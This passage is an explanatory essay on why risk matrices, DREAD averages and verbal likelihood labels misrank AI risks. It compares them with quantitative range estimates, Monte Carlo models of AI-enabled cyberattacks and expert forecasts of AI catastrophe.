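The ratings in this table don't come from multiplying likelihood by consequence. If both scales were numbered from 1 to 5, a likely, moderate risk and a possible, major one would each score 12, yet the first is rated Medium and the second High. The designers evidently worried more about bad consequences than about frequent ones. Officials must also give a reason for each rating, ideally in under 200 words. An appendix describes the consequence levels. For example, a brief technical inconvenience that doesn't prevent anyone from accessing public services is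 Insignificant.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* summarises broader advice from NIST and ISO, the international standards body. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework notes that organisations have to triage because resources are finite and risks differ in severity. ISO 31000 advises ranking risks by likelihood-weighted impact and allocating effort in proportion to expected harm. Allocating effort this way requires a ratio scale, but a register's two five-level scales don't establish that a risk scored 15 has three times the expected harm of one scored 5.

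### Averaging ranks

DREAD has the same weakness. Suppose one flaw in an AI assistant could expose every customer's conversations, but only to a skilled and lucky attacker, while another is middling in every respect:

| | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Average | Average of the squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 42.4 |
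| Flaw B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 36.0 |

B is worse by the ordinary average, but A is worse if every score is squared first, even though squaring keeps the scores in the same order. As with any average of ordinal ratings, the result depends on which numbers stand for the ratings, and nobody has measured whether a 10 for damage is five times as bad as a 2 or 25 times. OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores for the same reason.

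*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, though a careful study, also averages ranks. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, which the study numbered from 1 to 5 and averaged. Dangerous capabilities and competition between AI developers tied at 3.49. But in the percentages, which the study also published, the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm within five years, and competition 16.6%. The tie depends on how the levels are numbered. If Catastrophic counted as 10 instead of 5, the averages would be about 4.6 for dangerous capabilities and 4.3 for competition.

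### A smaller risk with a higher score

Here are two invented risks for a company with a customer service chatbot, rated with CSOAI's levels:

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot leaks customer records | 4% (level 2) | $9 million (level 4) | 2 × 4 = 8 | $360,000 |
| The chatbot promises refunds that the company has to honour | 45% (level 4) | $110,000 (level 3) | 4 × 3 = 12 | $49,500 |

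The expected loss is the chance of the event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes this as E[*L*] = P(*E*) × E[*L* | *E*], where *L* is the loss and *E* is the event. The leak has about seven times the expected loss of the refunds, but the register ranks the refunds first.

Each level covers such a wide range that a risk with a higher score may not be the bigger one. A risk with likelihood 2 and impact 4 scores 8, and its expected loss can be anywhere from $10,000 (1% of $1 million) to $500,000 (5% of $10 million). A risk with likelihood 4 and impact 3 scores 12, and its expected loss can be anywhere from $12,500 to $750,000. The two ranges overlap from $12,500 to $500,000, so a reader who knows only the scores knows very little about which risk is bigger.

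The error can waste money. Suppose a $100,000 safeguard would halve the chance of either event. It would save an average of $180,000 a year if used against leaks, but less than $25,000 a year if used against refunds. A manager who started with the higher score would spend the money on refunds.

Scores also mislead people about whether a safeguard worked. Pickering notes in *Risk matrices* that organisations re-rate a risk after adding a control to show that the control is effective. If a company lowers a likelihood from 4 to 3, a risk that scored 12 now scores 9, which looks like a quarter less risk. On CSOAI's scale, the same change could mean that the chance fell from 74% to 6%, or only from 26% to 24%.

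### Cox's case against risk matrices

A risk matrix is any table that turns a likelihood and an impact into a rating, with or without numbers. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

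His most striking claim is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms tend to be large. Take a matrix with only two levels on each scale, divided at a 50% chance and a $500,000 loss. A risk that is high on one scale is Medium, and a risk that is low on both is Low:

| Chance | Loss | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | $100,000 | Medium | $65,000 |
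| 35% | $400,000 | Low | $140,000 |
| 5% | $700,000 | Medium | $35,000 |

A manager who addressed the Medium risks first would do worse here than one who chose risks at random. AI registers could easily contain this pattern, because a chatbot may make small mistakes every day and a disastrous one very rarely.

Cox also worked out what a matrix must look like for its colours to agree even roughly with expected losses. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof for general readers. One consequence is that every cell in the lowest row and the lowest column must have the lowest rating, because each contains risks with expected losses of almost zero. The Australian matrix breaks this rule by rating some rare risks and some insignificant ones Medium. That could be a sensible precaution, but the ratings then reflect a policy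 rather than expected losses.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists 24 such problems, including a case from Cox in which a US military standard ranks two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

### Choices that change the ranking

Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, who studied matrices in the oil and gas industry, objected that the ranking depends on arbitrary choices by whoever designs the matrix. One is whether 5 or 1 stands for the worst level. It sounds like a matter of taste, but consider two risks:

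| Risk | If 5 is worst | If 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|
| Middling likelihood and impact | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| Remote chance of the worst impact | 1 × 5 = 5 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

If 5 is the worst rating, high scores come first, so the middling risk has priority. Reversing the scale so that 1 is worst leaves both risks' scores unchanged but puts low scores first, which gives the remote catastrophe priority.

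Numbering the levels from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5 can also reverse the ranking of two risks. When the levels start at 1, the remote catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5 and outranks a risk that is low on both scales, which scores 2 × 2 = 4. When they start at 0, the catastrophe scores 0 × 4 = 0 and the lesser risk scores 1 × 1 = 1.

Three researchers could not find any published scientific study showing that risk matrices improve risk decisions, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine. Their paper, *The risk of using risk matrices*, shares its title with a 2013 master's thesis that reviewed 30 industry papers that use or discuss matrices. The lack of studies doesn't prove that matrices make decisions worse in practice, since an organisation without one might decide even more carelessly.

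Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* reports that when Bratvold presented the work, practitioners replied that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws. Bratvold answered that matrices led to "the wrong conversation". He didn't think the alternative had to be an elaborate simulation.

Talbot (2018) makes a fuller case for matrices, arguing that they keep a workshop on track, produce results quickly and prompt a discussion that can be more useful than the rating. In a separate reply to critics, Talbot accepts most of their findings but argues that these reveal little about real use, because the critics test a poorly defined matrix apart from the inputs that people give it.

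Clear definitions reduce disagreement about which level to choose, but they can't restore information that the level leaves out. The chatbot example used clear definitions and exact inputs, and the ranking was still wrong. A good workshop may notice that a remote catastrophe has ended up near the bottom of the list.

Matrices work when risks are far apart. On CSOAI's scales, a risk with likelihood 5 and impact 4 has an expected loss of at least $750,000, while a risk with likelihood 2 and impact 2 has an expected loss of at most $2,500. The critics' objections have little force if a team uses its register only to separate such cases, but they do apply if the team ranks risks with close scores, such as putting a 12 above a 10.

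### When error is larger than the decimals

This section has so far assumed that raters know the true chance and loss. In practice they make mistakes, and averaging reduces their errors but doesn't eliminate them. Suppose each of five DREAD scores has a typical error (standard deviation) of one point. If the errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of 1 ÷ √5, or about 0.45 points.

If the errors tend to go the same way, they cancel less. With a correlation of *r* between them, the typical error is

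√((1 + 4*r*) ÷ 5).

This is about 0.77 points when *r* is 0.5, and 1 point when the errors are perfectly correlated. Errors can be correlated because a rater who has just read about a disastrous attack, or who misunderstands what the AI system can do, may score every factor too high.

DREAD averages move in steps of 0.2, much smaller than even the smallest of these errors. Suppose one flaw should score 5.4 and another 5.2. With unrelated errors of 0.45 on each average, the more serious flaw would get the higher score only about 62% of the time, so printing the decimal makes their order look more certain than it is.

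A rater who is always one point too strict does less damage to a ranking, because adding the same point to every flaw's score doesn't change the order. The extra point matters when the scores are compared with a fixed cut-off or another rater's scores.

Multiplying likelihood by impact enlarges rating errors. An entry with a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4 scores 12, but the correct score is 6 if both ratings are one level too high, or 20 if both are one level too low. The one-level error is an assumption, not a measurement from AI registers. For a rough check, a team could have two people fill in the same register separately and compare the scores.

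### Words can hide as much as numbers

Replacing the scores with words doesn't solve this, because people read the same word differently. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) studied how the public interpreted probability terms in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), such as "very likely", which the panel uses for a chance above 90%. Readers' estimates differed widely and were generally too close to 50%. Their views about climate change also affected how they read the terms. Readers understood the statements better when each term came with a numerical range.

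The study concerned climate reports, but AI risk registers use the same vocabulary. The IPCC uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66%, while level 4 on CSOAI's likelihood scale, "High", starts at 25%. Two managers could agree that a harmful chatbot answer is "likely" this year and have very different probabilities in mind.

A label can also hide uncertainty. Suppose one team is confident that a failure would do moderate harm, while another thinks the harm is equally likely to be minor or severe and writes "Moderate" as a compromise. In the Australian matrix, both teams would rate a possible failure Medium, although the second team's concern about severe harm would justify High. Readers couldn't tell the two entries apart. Cox similarly argues that people can't categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain.

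A rating of "Medium" can therefore overstate what is known as much as a score of 12 can, even though it looks less exact. With either, the reader needs to know which outcomes the rater considered and how sure the rater was. A guest blog for Wolters Kluwer, which cites the IPCC study, suggests that teams stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and instead work out how an accident could happen and whether the controls would prevent it. This is good advice for an AI agent whose permissions somebody can check, but teams still have to decide which of several agents to check first.

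### Estimates in real units

The main alternative is to estimate the chance as a percentage and the loss in dollars, deaths or whatever unit fits, with a range for each. Suppose that the chatbot's owner is 90% sure that each figure lies within these ranges:

| Risk | Chance in a year | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked records | 1–10% | $2 million to $30 million | $41,000 to $1.4 million |
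| Unauthorised refunds | 30–60% | $60,000 to $200,000 | $23,000 to $93,000 |

The last column assumes that the errors are independent and that estimates are as likely to be half the right figure as double it (a lognormal distribution). The ranges overlap, but under these assumptions the leak has about a 92% chance of having the larger expected loss. The owner can act on that without claiming to know that the leak's expected loss is exactly $360,000, and can see that better data on leaks would help more than better data on refunds.

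Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this approach on a much larger scale. They built models of nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, and estimated how much AI adds to the damage. In each model,

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

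They broke the chance of success down further into the steps of an attack, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. For one risk model, which covered ransomware against small businesses, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems of a given difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated again. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), this procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence.

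A computer then drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them, many times over, a method called Monte Carlo simulation. This produced a spread of possible damage instead of one figure.

The spread is wide, partly because uncertainty compounds. If four independent factors could each be off by a factor of three, their product could typically be off by a factor of nine. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their uncertainty grew with the capability of the imagined AI. A few extreme possibilities pulled the average above the middle half of the simulated results, which a single "expected damage" figure would have hidden.

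The experts' ranges weren't always believable. Experts far from the group's view should usually give wider ranges, but the correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 to 0.8. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of the figure without it, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline.

For the other eight risk models, the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts. They could compare its estimates with human ones on the ransomware model, where its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. However, its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold.

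In two of the nine models, current AI appeared to reduce the expected damage. The researchers traced this partly to the simulated experts' narrow ranges. The baseline had included a small chance of very large losses, but the language model left out those extremes, and this false precision lowered the average and helped reverse the direction of the result.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers so that other experts could see which assumption they disagreed with, which is hard to do with a single score of 12 in a register. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of the project, the human estimates for one attack took eight weeks and $10,000. Few companies would spend that much time and money on each line of a register, but the chatbot's owner could fill in the four ranges above in an afternoon.

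### Do detailed models hide the uncertainty?

A commenter on that summary argued that asking experts directly about total damage would work better than multiplying many small estimates. The models hold defences constant and treat the factors as independent, but a profitable attack attracts more attackers, and heavy losses push defenders to improve. The commenter also distrusted the easy agreement on narrow questions. If experts agree on every step but not on the total, they disagree about how the steps combine, which the modeller has decided for them.

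The project's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked to estimate a total may each be imagining a different scenario. They conceded that they didn't know whether this benefit remained after multiplying the narrow estimates together, and they hadn't yet checked their models against real incidents. Until someone does that check, a detailed model is more useful for finding where people disagree than for resolving the disagreement.

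The team takes encouragement from nuclear power, where estimating risks helped identify dangers even though the estimates were disputed. In 1975, a US study known as WASH-1400 estimated the probability of a reactor accident. The nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had identified seemingly minor events as the main source of danger, and the Three Mile Island accident that same year began with such events.

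Nuclear reactors are easier to model than AI misuse, because engineers know how the parts connect and don't have to allow for an attacker who adapts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot, identifies the lack of historical precedents as a particular difficulty, since it makes modellers depend on expert opinion. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overrate a danger because a recent failure made headlines, and that simulation can't correct poor inputs.

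### Events without precedent

Risk scores are most doubtful for events that have never happened. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or a reliable theory. Insurers have records of car accidents, and astronomers have a theory of asteroid impacts and thousands of small impacts to count. There is neither for human extinction caused by AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as guesses.

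Those guesses vary widely. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Closer agreement between models wouldn't necessarily make their risk estimates more accurate, because models can share mistakes, as they did when choosing CVSS metrics. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) found that the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, and that newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models.

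Narrow intervals can mislead in the same way. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around its 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities. The interval shows how far the panel's average might move with a different sample of similar experts, not where the true chance probably lies. Individual experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes, and the study describes its figures as expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

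Results from another panel suggest that such estimates may depend a lot on who is asked and how. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would happen by 2031, which implies a probability of roughly 16% by that year. That is lower than the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone, even though the earlier study's threshold for deaths was a million rather than 50. The earlier study also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy and wasn't limited to single events, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, it is unlikely that both sets of figures are accurate to the nearest percentage point.

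Very small probabilities raise a further problem, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, illustrated with safety estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. A calculated risk holds only if the calculation is sound. If *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(disaster) = P(disaster | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(disaster | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose a safety case for an AI system gives the risk of disaster as one in a million. Suppose also that the safety case has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a serious mistake, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. The possible mistake adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the calculated risk, so adding decimal places to the original figure would be pointless.

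Words are not a safer choice than numbers. A government that calls extinction "unlikely" still has to decide how much to spend on preventing it, and readers can't tell whether "unlikely" means 10% or one in a million. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes a reasonable middle position, that a single probability can be informative if its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and definition of the outcome are clear. For loss of control over AI, even those conditions may be too hard to meet at present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists detailed threat modelling and uncertainty estimation among the missing evidence, and the team behind the nine cyberattack models is using a more qualitative approach for this risk.

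### What events can prove wrong

Unlike a bare score, a probability can be checked against events, as EPSS forecasts for ordinary software flaws can. If a company gives 50 AI risks a 10% chance each for the coming year and 20 of them happen, its estimates were too low, unless one underlying failure caused many of them. No number of incidents could contradict a score of 12, because the score doesn't predict anything. A named level can also be checked if it comes with a percentage range. For example, 40 risks at CSOAI's level 4, which means a 25–75% chance, should produce between about 10 and 30 events a year.

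Loss estimates can also be checked. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030, and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case.

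Some forecasts about AI have already failed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Most of the experts expected those abilities between 2030 and 2040. But the institute and its partner SecureBio found that in 2025 OpenAI's o3 could already match a group of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. This doesn't show whether 1.5% is right, but it shows that the experts expected the abilities too late, on a question they knew well, which a register entry of "likelihood 2" could not have revealed.

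Forecasts of the rarest events are hard to check against outcomes. A year without a human-caused epidemic fits a forecast of 0.3% about as well as one of 1.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be reasonably sure which forecaster was better. For catastrophes, then, people can only test forecasts of the steps that might lead to them, such as when a model gains an ability or how often a safeguard fails.
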